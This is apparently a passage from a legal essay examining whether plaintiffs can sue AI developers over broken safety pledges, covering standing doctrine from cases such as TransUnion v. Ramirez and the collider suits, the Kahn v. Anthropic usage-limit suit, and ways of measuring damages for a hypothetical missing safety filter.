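The D.C. Circuit's opinion can support either judge. It said that an individual's 1 in 200,000 risk was sufficient, and only then mentioned the two to four members. If the individual risk was enough by itself, anyone who could prove a 1 in 200,000 chance of global disaster would have standing, and Wagner's only problem on this point was a lack of proof. If the court relied on the near-certainty that some member would fall ill, proving a small risk of global disaster would not have helped him. The order of the court's sentences shows little about which reading is right, because the court expressly declined to say whether judges should decide standing by numbers.

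The decision is a better fit for AI harms that affect people one at a time. If a developer dropped a safeguard against dangerous medical advice, for example, a large group of users could argue that some of its members would almost certainly follow bad advice and get hurt.

### Later doubts about counting members

The D.C. Circuit began to doubt its earlier position within a year. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a consumer group with 130,000 members challenged a federal rule on warning lights for underinflated tires. The group argued that the rule was too weak and that a stronger one would spare several hundred Americans a year from injuries in crashes.

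Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote that combining 130,000 remote claims was no better than bringing one. He would have found no standing under the Supreme Court's decisions alone, but because of NRDC's case and an earlier one about forest fires, he asked Public Citizen for more evidence. It had to show both that the weak rule substantially increased its members' risk and that their total risk, including the increase, was substantial. The court dismissed the case the following year.

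Kavanaugh also rejected the idea that exposure to a risk is itself an injury. If it were, he reasoned, any possible future harm would count as a present one, and the imminence requirement would exclude nobody. This is a serious obstacle for AI plaintiffs, because before a disaster they can point only to the added risk.

But one part of Kavanaugh's opinion helps plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe. Tan reports that the government argued in the collider case that Sancho's injury was not personal to him, because the collider could hurt him only by destroying the whole world. Kavanaugh treated car-crash injuries as personal no matter how many people suffer them, and the same presumably applies to deaths from an epidemic or a black hole. The main difficulty for these plaintiffs is the catastrophe's low probability, not the number of other people it would kill.

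In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court cast further doubt on basing standing on the number of members a group has. Environmental groups had challenged how the government approved certain projects in national forests. Four dissenting justices thought the groups had standing because they had so many members that some were likely enough to be affected. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a test based on "statistical probability" would "make a mockery of our prior cases", as the ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor* reports. A group must generally identify a particular member who faces harm.

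That puts NRDC's victory in doubt, since nobody can say in advance which members will get skin cancer. NRDC could reply that evidence about cancer is always statistical, whereas a hiker can say which forest she plans to visit. A group suing over a doomsday risk can easily identify a member who would be harmed, because the disaster would harm them all, but it can't show that the disaster is likely.

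### Can a judge assess the danger without settling the science?

Even a generous rule about small risks requires evidence of how big the risk is. In the collider case that evidence was theoretical physics, which hardly any judge could check. Johnson argues that a judge can instead assess how likely the experts are to be wrong by looking at things courts examine all the time. The judge can ask whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly, whether the calculations could contain mistakes, whether the scientists' culture discourages doubt, and whether they have a personal stake in the answer.

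He found several reasons for concern at CERN. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later theorists showed that the collider could, if space has extra dimensions. Physicists then argued that any such black hole would evaporate, but in 2004 a respected expert on evaporation questioned that. By 2008 CERN was relying on a new argument based on observations of white dwarf stars. Every major safety paper had at least one author with ties to the laboratories. Four physicists had described a one-in-5,000 risk of destroying the Earth as "comfortable". That risk is forty times the individual risk in NRDC's case. One of the four, Frank Wilczek, also joined a physicists' brief in *Sancho*.

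Some of Johnson's other evidence is thin. For example, he treats a CERN physicist's joke about the laser pointer in his hand as a warning to dissenters. A bigger limitation is that his method measures how far to trust a promise of safety rather than how dangerous the machine is. A judge who disregarded everything CERN's physicists said would still have no reason to expect a black hole. Johnson thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

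He does show that judges have acted on small risks before. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), a railroad sued a mining company whose digging threatened to bring a mountainside down onto its track. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because a landslide would have to coincide with a passing train to kill anyone. The appeals court reversed, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, those words would justify closing the railroad too. The railroad also owned the track below the mountain, which gave it an obvious stake that Wagner lacked.

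If a judge multiplied the probability of a disaster by its cost, her choice of inputs would mostly determine the result. Richard Posner, a federal judge, tried this calculation for an earlier collider on Long Island. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, assumed a yearly risk of one in 10 million, and calculated that the project would lose $100 million overall. Johnson then replaced two of Posner's guesses with similar ones. He valued a life at $35,000 instead of $50,000, and the yearly benefit of the research at $350 million instead of $250 million. The loss became a gain of $1.1 billion. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion risk is too much.

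This supports the usual reply to Johnson, that courts lack the competence to decide such cases and should leave them to politics. Kavanaugh also worried that if a small increase in risk were enough for standing, almost anyone could challenge almost any government decision, since almost all of them slightly raise somebody's risk. Johnson concedes that courts must not let frivolous objectors halt any science that is too complicated for a judge. But he points out that if courts always decline these cases, only the scientists who want to run an experiment decide whether it is safe. He is right where no regulator exists, but a legislature could create an expert agency, which would probably assess safety better than one judge with ten days to prepare for a hearing.

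A binding safety pledge could spare a judge from having to estimate the chance of an epidemic. Johnson notes that if an official safety standard had applied to the collider and CERN had violated it, an injunction would have been a "slam dunk". A pledge with legal force could serve as such a standard, and the judge could then check whether the developer had kept it. A federal court would still have to find first that the plaintiff had standing.

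### Avoiding the question of probability

Judges can also dismiss a case about a large, widely shared danger without deciding how likely it is. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), another unpublished decision, children and young adults challenged three executive orders on energy, saying the orders would worsen climate change. The court ruled against them on June 2 and expressly left open whether their injuries counted under Article III.

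The court found that the plaintiffs could only speculate that the orders would cause the many agency actions they feared. Agencies might take similar actions under other legal powers, so blocking the orders might not help. The court also held that the injunction was beyond a federal judge's power, because she would have to supervise national energy policy and check each new decision for hidden reliance on the orders. The trial judge had predicted hearings that would last for the participants' "collective lifetimes".

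Hunt's broad request would have raised a similar problem, but an order to keep one model offline until a promised filter works would be far easier to supervise.

### Do the developers' own warnings help?

CERN's safety report found "no basis for any concerns". AI developers have often said nearly the opposite about their own technology. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw about a 25 percent chance of things going very badly with AI. A plaintiff can use a company's statements as evidence against it, and a judge might find them persuasive because companies do not usually exaggerate the dangers of what they sell. (A cynic would reply that such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is.)

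AI plaintiffs can also get better evidence than Wagner could. Johnson observes that the only way to confirm the black-hole theory was to destroy the planet. But a developer can test whether a model helps a novice design a pathogen without anyone making it, and outside experts can repeat the test. An AI plaintiff should therefore find it much easier to show the "credible threat" that the Ninth Circuit found missing in *Sancho*.

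But a dangerous capability doesn't by itself make a disaster probable. A test may show that a model could help a terrorist, but it doesn't show how many terrorists will try or whether they will succeed. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule something out is likewise a reason for caution, not an estimate of likelihood.

Amodei's estimate covers the whole technology over an unstated period, but someone suing over one broken pledge needs to know how much breaking it raised the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 25 percent if a developer keeps its pledge and 25.1 percent if it doesn't. The total risk is clearly substantial, but the D.C. Circuit also requires a substantial increase, and the developer would argue that a tenth of a percentage point is too small. It could also blame the other 25 points on its competitors.

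The most useful evidence would be the developer's own estimate of the risk from a particular model with and without the promised safeguard. A plaintiff who found an estimate that put the added risk to her at one in ten would have a serious argument under *Susan B. Anthony List*. If the estimate were one in a thousand, she would have to rely on NRDC's case, and Kavanaugh's opinion suggests that even the D.C. Circuit might not extend it to her claim. If such estimates start to get companies sued, lawyers will advise developers to stop writing them down.

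## Suing for money over a risk that never came true: TransUnion v. Ramirez

Hunt and Wagner both sought injunctions. A person exposed to a danger could instead sue for money, arguing that the exposure itself was a wrong even though the danger never materialized. That claim will now usually fail in federal court because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Maxima at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. After the dealership ran a credit check, a salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her own name. The credit bureau TransUnion had put an alert on his report because his name matched an entry on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion compared only first and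 last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate. It also lets consumers sue for statutory damages, which fall within a range set by the law and don't require proof of a loss. The jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced this to about $40 million.

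Before the trial, the two sides agreed that TransUnion sent reports on only 1,853 of these people to potential creditors during the seven months the class covered. The other 6,332 had the same misleading alert in their files but never proved that any lender had seen it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could claim damages for the inaccurate alerts.

### Why 6,332 people got nothing

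Brett Kavanaugh, who had doubted NRDC's theory of risk as a lower-court judge, wrote the majority opinion. He took his test from *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a case about a people-search website that allegedly described an unmarried man as a wealthy husband and father. Under that test, an intangible harm can be concrete if it has a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit, even if the two do not match exactly.

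The harm to the 1,853 class members resembled defamation. TransUnion objected that its alerts called people only a "potential match", which was literally true, but the Court thought the harm of being labeled a potential terrorist was close enough to that of being labeled a terrorist. The other 6,332 class members' claims failed because defamation requires that a third party receive the statement, and no third party had received their alerts. Kavanaugh compared their files to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

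Congress had given all 8,185 people a cause of action, but the majority held that courts must still decide for themselves whether a plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm. Congress can give legal protection to a harm that already exists in the real world, but it may not "simply enact an injury into existence". Kavanaugh imagined a factory that illegally pollutes land in Maine. The landowner can sue, but an unharmed person in Hawaii cannot, even if Congress offers them statutory damages. Otherwise, he reasoned, Congress could let almost anyone sue over almost any violation, and unelected private lawyers would make enforcement decisions that belong to the executive branch.

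The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion could have sent out their alerts at any moment. The Court replied that a plaintiff must establish standing separately for each remedy. An imminent and substantial risk can support an injunction, because the order may prevent the harm. Damages compensate for past harm, so a past risk supports them only if it hurt the plaintiff. Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, she has no grounds to sue. He added that the 6,332 had not shown that disclosure was likely, or even that they knew about the alerts, so many of them would have learned of their injury only when they were compensated for it.

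The class also brought two claims about TransUnion's letters. The first letter left out the alerts, and the second disclosed them but left out a required summary of rights. Only Ramirez had standing for these claims, because there was no evidence that anyone else in the class had even opened the letters. A customer who sued an AI developer for putting a required safety disclosure in the wrong format could expect the same result as the rest of the class.

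### Justice Thomas's dissent

Clarence Thomas, one of the Court's most conservative justices, wrote the main dissent, joined by the three liberal justices. He argued that early American courts distinguished between duties owed to a particular person and duties owed to the whole community. If someone violated a duty owed to you personally, you could sue without proving any further loss. A landowner could sue a trespasser who had damaged nothing, and the first federal copyright statute, in 1790, let authors collect a fixed sum from infringers without showing lost sales. Only a person suing over a duty owed to the public had to show special damage.

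In Justice Thomas's view, all 8,185 class members should have won. *SCOTUS Opinion*, a summary by the law firm Jackson & Campbell, explains that he thought TransUnion had violated duties it owed to each of them. He thought Congress was entitled to create the corresponding rights, and that judges who decide which of those rights deserve protection take power from the legislature while claiming to defend the separation of powers.

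Thomas also believed the 6,332 class members passed the majority's own test. TransUnion had sent creditors the reports of nearly a quarter of the class in just seven months, and he asked what percentage would be enough if that was not enough. He also thought that getting a letter suggesting you might be a terrorist was obviously harmful.

TransUnion had faced this problem before. It had matched Sandra Jean Cortez, born in May 1944, with Sandra Cortes Quintero, a woman on the government's list who was born in June 1971. A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 in actual damages and $750,000 in punitive damages, and a judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. The jurors also wrote on the verdict form, urging TransUnion to overhaul its business practices.

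Justice Elena Kagan dissented separately. She said the Court had ruled "for the first time" that a specific class of plaintiffs could not bring a suit that Congress had allowed (Barker, 2021, *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*). Unlike Thomas, she would still have required a concrete injury. But she expected the two approaches to give the same result in nearly every case (Howe, 2021, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*).

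The dissenters seem right about the credit files, because TransUnion's business is selling credit reports and the risk that it would sell one was hardly speculative. But among people who fear an AI disaster, Thomas's theory would mainly help those to whom the developer owed a personal duty, such as customers with a contract. A duty not to raise the risk of an epidemic is owed to everybody, so Hunt would have needed to show special damage under Thomas's rule too. A legislature could try to help more people by declaring that developers owe the duty to each resident individually, but the majority said that relabeling a public interest as an individual right does not create standing.

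### Applying the split to the release with no victims

Suppose the model in our hypothetical is released without the promised filter, and a resident sues for $1,000 for six months of exposure to the risk of an epidemic. If no epidemic has happened, she is like the woman who got home safely, and the federal court will dismiss her claim, even if a federal statute awards $1,000 to every exposed resident.

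She could still seek an injunction while the filter is missing, if she can show that the danger is imminent and substantial. If the developer installs the filter before the hearing, the court will probably have nothing left to order, and the developer will have broken its pledge without paying anything to the people it endangered.

This weakens the incentive to be careful. In the earlier example, the developer's expected liability was too small to justify a $1 billion filter. If everyone exposed could collect for the risk itself, the developer would owe the full $5 billion of expected harm, which it could afford, and buying the filter would make sense. But each American would receive only about $15, and the court would need a reliable estimate of a one-in-a-thousand risk, which Kavanaugh's rule makes unnecessary.

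The 1,853 had each suffered a complete, traditional harm as soon as a creditor received the report on them. The resident might argue that she belongs with them because the developer gave its dangerous model to millions of strangers instead of keeping it in-house, but releasing a model discloses nothing about her. Gunpowder may be a better historical counterpart. Eighteenth-century English law treated storing too much of it in a town as a public nuisance, even before any explosion. But stopping a public nuisance was mainly up to officials, and a private person who sued over one had to show special damage.

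### Anxiety and precautions

The majority left open whether the distress of knowing about a risk could itself be a concrete injury. The 6,332 class members had offered no evidence of such distress.

Data-breach cases test this idea, because the victims know that a thief may have their details but not whether anyone will use them. Before *TransUnion*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, let Barnes & Noble customers sue over money spent on credit monitoring and time lost, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seventh Circuit Finds That Intangible Breach Injuries Satisfy Spokeo* (2018). After *TransUnion*, a divided panel of the same court dismissed a suit against insurers whose website had leaked driver's license numbers. It held that the plaintiffs' worry was not a concrete injury, according to Orrick's *7th Circuit affirms dismissal of proposed Driver's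 Privacy Protection Act class action* (2023).

The Third Circuit was more receptive to such claims in *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), where hackers had posted a former employee's financial details on the dark web. The court held that if the risk of identity theft is substantial, the distress it causes or money spent on monitoring can support a damages claim.

Most residents who are worried about AI would not meet that condition. Criminals steal financial data to use it, whereas hardly any subscribers want to start an epidemic. If a resident pays for therapy because of the missing filter, the expense is real, but like the travel costs in *Clapper*, it would not give her standing unless she could show that the danger behind it was substantial.

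### Raw Story's copyright suit against OpenAI

Judges have already disagreed about how to apply *TransUnion* to an AI company. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits intentionally removing identifying information, such as an article's title and author, with reason to know that this will enable or conceal copyright infringement (Crouch, *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, 2024). In February 2024, the news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI, alleging that it had done this to their articles before training ChatGPT on them.

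Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit that November. She held that removing the information caused no concrete injury unless OpenAI also disseminated the articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024). The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in TransUnion about credit files that were never sent to third parties. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) reports that the publishers lacked standing to seek either damages or an injunction, and that McMahon refused to let them amend their complaint.

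Her colleagues in New York ruled differently on the same kind of claim. Judge Jed Rakoff found standing for The Intercept, a news site, because its injury was of a kind that copyright law had long recognized (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein also found standing in a group of cases that included the Daily News (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). But in June he refused to reconsider Raw Story's dismissal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI litigation.

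On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, vacated the dismissal and ordered the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint (Raw Story, 2026). The vote was two to one, according to *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). Judge Richard Wesley wrote that OpenAI's alleged method of removing the information involved making unauthorized copies of the articles, which was enough for standing. He left "for another day" whether removal is an injury by itself. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the information attached.

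Other plaintiffs can use Wesley's approach by looking for an injury courts have long recognized in the way a company committed a modern violation. The approach is harder to use against a broken safety pledge, because launching a model without a filter doesn't take anything from a resident, whereas copying an article invades its publisher's right.

### Is a broken contract an injury?

A customer with a contract has a better argument, because lawsuits over broken promises have a long history. Under the common law, the judge-made law that American courts inherited from England, a contract gave each side a right to the other's performance, and breaking the promise violated that right. If a supplier delivered a day late and the buyer lost nothing, the buyer could still win nominal damages, a token sum such as a dollar.

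The U.S. Supreme Court had relied on this history less than four months before *TransUnion*, in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021). A public college in Georgia had stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from sharing his Christian faith on campus. The college then changed its policies and he graduated, so he no longer needed an injunction. The lower courts dismissed the case because they thought a claim for nominal damages was not enough for it to continue (Howe, 2021). The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that nominal damages can redress a completed violation of a legal right, because common-law courts awarded them in similar cases.

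That satisfies redressability, but a plaintiff must also show an injury in fact, and Uzuegbunam had one because the college had silenced him. A commentary on JD Supra predicted that courts would probably confine the decision to constitutional cases, although "uninjured" plaintiffs might try to use it in others. The Supreme Court then made that harder in *TransUnion*, where it wrote that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact".

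The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit applied that principle to contracts in *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). The University of Chicago had given Google anonymized patient records for a project to predict patients' future health needs. Dinerstein, a former patient, said sharing the records broke promises in the hospital's privacy notice and in a form he had signed on admission. The trial judge had accepted in 2020 that he had standing for the contract claim, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). The appeals court disagreed, holding that a breach without actual harm is not enough for standing and that the risk of Google identifying him from the records was hypothetical.

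Dinerstein was in a similar position to a subscriber suing over a safety framework. He claimed that an institution's published policy was part of his contract, and the alleged breach had no visible consequences. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2023) notes that the court never decided whether the privacy notice was a contract. An AI subscriber would face the same question about a safety framework.

Other federal courts treat a breach of contract as enough for standing. In *Kuhns v. Scottrade* (2017), a case about a hacked brokerage, the Eighth Circuit held that a party to a broken contract has standing whatever the merits of the claim. After *TransUnion*, the Fifth Circuit accepted a breach as an injury in *Denning v. Bond Pharmacy* (2022), though the plaintiff still lost on redressability. Tycko & Zavareei's *Class Action Appellate Digest* (2023) said that the Seventh Circuit had deepened a split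 that could reach the Supreme Court. Garmisa reported in the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin that trial judges in New York and the District of Columbia have since rejected the Seventh Circuit's approach. The Supreme Court does not appear to have taken up the question.

The Seventh Circuit's critics have the stronger argument. Kavanaugh worried about Congress letting strangers enforce public law in place of the executive. Contracts don't create that problem, because only the parties (and sometimes an intended beneficiary) can enforce them, and enforcing them was never a prosecutor's job. The Seventh Circuit can still point out that *TransUnion* requires a traditional kind of harm, which a traditional kind of lawsuit doesn't by itself establish.

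The split matters most to a subscriber who cannot show that she overpaid, perhaps because the model works just as well for her without the filter. A federal court in Chicago would dismiss her case, but in a court that accepts breach as an injury she might win a dollar, access to the developer's internal tests, and a public finding that it broke its promise. The total can grow in a class action. In *Cummings v. Connell* (2005), a dispute over union fees, the Ninth Circuit held that each class member was entitled to a separate dollar. Under that rule, a class of ten million subscribers would be entitled to $10 million.

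She could also avoid the dispute by suing in state court. If the developer moved the case to federal court and that court found she lacked standing, it would normally send the case back. Thomas warned in his dissent that TransUnion's victory might be pyrrhic, because state courts could become the only place to bring such claims.

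## What lost safety is worth: Kahn v. Anthropic and the measurement of damages

A subscriber who paid for a safer model than she received has lost money, and federal courts readily accept that as an injury, even after *TransUnion*. The harder part of her case is proving how much she lost.

The closest recent lawsuit is about usage limits on Anthropic's more expensive Claude subscriptions, not safety. Karl Kahn, who lives in Washington, D.C., sued the company in June 2026. The Pro plan cost $17 to $20 a month. Anthropic advertised two larger plans, Max 5x at $100 and Max 20x at $200, as giving five and twenty times more usage than Pro. The multiples were accurate for each five-hour session, but subscribers also had weekly limits, which did not rise in proportion.

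Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) calculated the difference from emails Anthropic had sent separately to subscribers on each plan. Most Pro users could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model. Max 5x users could expect 140 to 280 hours and Max 20x users 240 to 480, only 3.5 and 6 times as much as Pro.

A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, joined the case, a proposed class action on behalf of Max subscribers. On November 6, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of it go ahead in an *Order on Motion to Dismiss*. He reasoned that because customers pay monthly, they could plausibly expect the premium for a Max plan to buy five or twenty times more usage per month. Anthropic argued that its website explained the limits, but Tse wrote that the explanation was "two hyperlinks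 away from the primary sales pages", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*.

The claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract survived, and so did Smith's claim under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under that act because Kahn had not given enough detail to show he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. He also dismissed claims under two other California statutes. The plaintiffs had until December 2 to amend, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026). Tse had to assume their allegations were true, so he has not found that Anthropic misled anyone.

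The first injury Kahn alleges is that he overpaid. Anthropic raised three objections to the Consumers Legal Remedies Act claim: that its advertising would not deceive a reasonable consumer, that a Claude subscription is neither a "good" nor a "service", and that the plaintiffs were not "consumers". It did not add the objection that overpaying is no injury, which would have been hard to argue.

Nobody has yet decided how much each subscriber lost, but Anthropic's newer prices can be used to estimate it. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has replaced Max 20x with Ultra, which also costs $200 but for which Anthropic promises ten times Pro's weekly usage. For the $100 plan, Anthropic now promises five times Pro's usage per week as well as per session. Both plans therefore cost $20 for each multiple of Pro's weekly usage. At that rate, a Max 20x subscriber who received six times Pro's usage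 got $120 of value and overpaid by $80 a month.

But contract law normally aims to give customers what the seller promised. Twenty times Pro's usage would be worth $400 at the same rate, so under the contract claim he might argue that he lost $280 a month, more than he paid. Both figures ignore the value of the larger session allowance, which he did receive.

### Did anyone pay for the safeguard?

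A subscriber to the hypothetical model released without its biological-weapons filter could make the same argument as Kahn. She paid for a model with a filter and got one without. But a filter, unlike hours of usage, has no listed price, and she may never have thought about it when she subscribed.

California's consumer statutes require "a causal connection or reliance", a rule that *Kapil v. Apple Inc* (2025), from the same federal court, applies to both false statements and omissions of important facts. Kahn says he saw the usage claims on the pages where he bought his plans, but hardly anyone reads a safety framework before signing up for a chatbot. If an explanation two links from the sales page is too remote to correct a customer's impression, a pledge in a long technical document is probably too remote to create one. The subscriber's case would be much stronger if the developer had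 advertised its safeguards next to the price.

She could instead base her claim on what the developer did not tell her. In a class action over car seats, a federal judge in California dismissed claims that the manufacturer had misrepresented its products' safety but allowed claims based on omissions, according to *Judge Dismisses False Advertising Claims In Car Seat Suit, Allows Omission Claims* (Mealey's, 2026). A developer that knowingly released a model without its filter and did not tell buyers might face a similar claim. The subscriber would still have to show that she would have acted differently had she known.

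The developer would reply that a parent buys a safe car seat to protect her own child, whereas a filter against biological weapons mostly protects strangers. But people sometimes pay for benefits to strangers. In *Merrell v. Florida Crystals Corp*, a shopper sued over a label's promise to "Help Save the Planet". She said it led her to believe that the farming behind the product was doing so. The US District Court for the Northern District of California let her file a new complaint explaining more clearly how the label was misleading. A court could ask for a similar explanation from a subscriber suing over a vague statement such as "we put safety first".

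An economist would typically estimate the filter's dollar value with a survey in which people choose between imaginary subscriptions. The plans would differ in price, speed, usage limits and whether the filter was running. If people were about equally likely to choose a $20 plan with the filter and the same plan without it for $19, the filter would be worth about $1 a month to them.

An obvious weakness of such a survey is that it reminds people of a filter they had forgotten or never heard of. It also measures what buyers would pay, whereas the overpayment depends on what the developer would have charged. If competitors with weaker pledges charge the same $20, the developer will argue that the premium is zero.

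Evidence from before the lawsuit would be more convincing. The developer's market research might show that safety attracts customers, or its sales staff might have used the pledge to win over hospitals and banks. It would also help if many customers cancelled after the news of the missing filter. Business customers may be the most likely to have asked about safeguards, but as Kahn's difficulty shows, commercial users cannot sue under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act and would have to rely on their contracts or on other laws.

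### The price premium, with invented numbers

Suppose the developer has ten million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, the promised filter accounts for 5 percent of that price, and skipping it saved the developer $50 million. Suppose also that the missing filter added a 1-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. These invented numbers replace the ones in the earlier example.

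Under the price-premium approach, subscribers each overpaid by $12 a year, or $120 million in total. That is more than the developer saved, so a company that put its chance of losing such a case above about 42 percent would do better to install the filter. But that result depends heavily on the 5 percent estimate. If the jury believed the developer's economist and settled on 2 percent, the total would be $48 million, and the developer would save money by skipping the filter even if it was certain to lose. Free users paid no premium, so they would get nothing.

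A full refund would total $2.4 billion, but it is hard to justify because buyers could still use the model to write emails and code. In another case before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs accepted that to win a full refund as damages they would have to show that the products had "essentially no market value". They hoped to avoid this requirement by asking for restitution, in which a court orders a defendant to return money it should not have kept. That may not help much, since California courts usually subtract the value of what the buyer received when they calculate restitution too.

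### The cost of the filter

Courts sometimes award a customer the cost of finishing the job. A homeowner whose builder leaves out the insulation can usually recover the price of hiring someone else to install it. On the invented numbers, adding the missing filter would cost $50 million, or $5 per subscriber.

A subscriber, however, cannot hire someone else to put a filter on the developer's model. If she gets $5, she will spend it on something else and the model will be as dangerous as before. Courts are also reluctant to award the cost of a repair when it far exceeds what the repair is worth to the plaintiff. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal* (1962), a mining company broke its promise to restore an Oklahoma couple's farm after digging it up. The work would have cost about $29,000 but would have raised the farm's value by only $300, and the state's supreme court awarded $300. A single subscriber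 who sued for the cost of the whole filter would be seeking $50 million for a loss of $12.

Disgorgement, which takes away the wrongdoer's gain, might also produce $50 million, since the developer saved that much. This would depart from the traditional rule, as shown by *City of New Orleans v. Firemen's Charitable Association* (1891), which involved almost exactly the problem of a broken safety pledge with no victims. In the 1880s New Orleans paid a firemen's association to protect the city. After the contract ended, the city learned that the association had saved about $40,000 by keeping fewer men and horses and less hose than it had promised. The city could not point to any fire that the missing men and equipment would have put out sooner, and the Louisiana Supreme Court refused to make the association pay back what it had saved.

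American law has since become more favorable to such claims. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, said in 2011 that someone who profits from deliberately breaking a contract may have to give up the profit, including money saved, if ordinary damages would not adequately protect the other side. The U.S. Supreme Court drew on this rule in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), after Nebraska had used more than its share of a river. It ordered Nebraska to pay Kansas $1.8 million on top of the $3.7 million that Kansas had lost.

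Disgorging the $50 million would still be a weak deterrent. A developer that has to return what it saved is no worse off than if it had kept its promise, so breaking the promise is profitable on average if there is any chance that nobody will find out.

A court could make disgorgement more effective by counting everything the developer gained from the breach. In the hypothetical case, the developer skipped the filter mainly because a competitor was about to launch. If waiting for the filter would have delayed the release by three months, the developer earned up to $600 million in subscription revenue while it should not have been selling the model. The developer would fairly object that many of those subscribers would otherwise have been paying for its older model, but this reduces the figure without eliminating it.

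### Paying for the danger itself

The measures so far leave out the danger that made people want a filter. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss has an expected cost of $1 billion, or about 12.5 cents for each of the world's 8 billion people.

*TransUnion* rules out damages on this basis in federal court unless the exposure has itself caused some separate harm, and state courts have also been hesitant to award them. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), a town's landfill had polluted residents' well water with toxic chemicals. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to compensate them for a higher risk of cancer that their experts had not quantified.

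Some courts do award damages for a lost chance in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had allegedly cut a patient's chance of surviving lung cancer from 39 to 25 percent. Washington's supreme court let his widow sue over the lost chance, but the patient had already died by then.

Courts also weigh expected harm to decide whether a defendant was careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 decision about a tugboat that did not carry a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one either, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it, so the court found a breach of the duty of care. By the same reasoning, a developer that saves $50 million by creating $1 billion of expected harm has clearly been careless. However, the tugboat's owner had to pay only because the cargo had sunk.

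Even if a court awarded damages for expected harm, the award might not deter the developer. At 12.5 cents each, about 340 million Americans would receive a total of roughly $43 million, which is less than the filter cost. Most of the danger falls on people in other countries, who would have to join the suit or bring their own.

Medical monitoring is a more established way to compensate people who are not yet ill. In *Ayers* the New Jersey court approved about $8 million for regular checkups, though it refused damages for the risk itself. California allows similar awards to healthy people who have had significant exposure to a toxic substance, if doctors would recommend the tests. But in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997) the U.S. Supreme Court denied a lump sum for future checkups to a healthy railroad worker whose job had covered him in asbestos dust, partly because so many people have had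 some exposure to toxic substances.

These awards do not depend on having bought anything from the defendant, which helps the worried resident, but no doctor can examine her for an epidemic that hasn't started. The nearest equivalent would be an order that the developer fund a public system to test wastewater for new pathogens. The system might be worth the money, but such an order would extend the law considerably, because the resident has not absorbed anything harmful and may never do so. The cost of the tests is also a poor measure of the danger, since a wastewater program costs much the same whether the risk is one in ten thousand or one in a million.

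### Agreeing on a sum beforehand

The parties to a contract can avoid these calculations by agreeing in advance on the amount that one must pay for breaking a promise, which lawyers call liquidated damages. Cloud-computing companies do something similar when they credit customers for downtime. American courts generally refuse to enforce such a clause if the sum is really a penalty, but enforce it if the sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, as the loss from a missing safeguard would be.

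A hospital chain could insist, for example, that a developer pay it $1 million for every week a model runs without the promised filter. If the developer broke the promise and refused to pay, the hospital would sue over an unpaid debt, which should satisfy even the Seventh Circuit.

Ordinary subscribers have to accept the developer's terms. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that consumers have little or no power to negotiate, and that courts still uphold disclaimers for software, though they threw out the ones that once protected makers of physical products. A developer could still choose to offer a fixed refund. The offer would cost nothing if the company kept its word, and it would show customers that the company expected to keep it.

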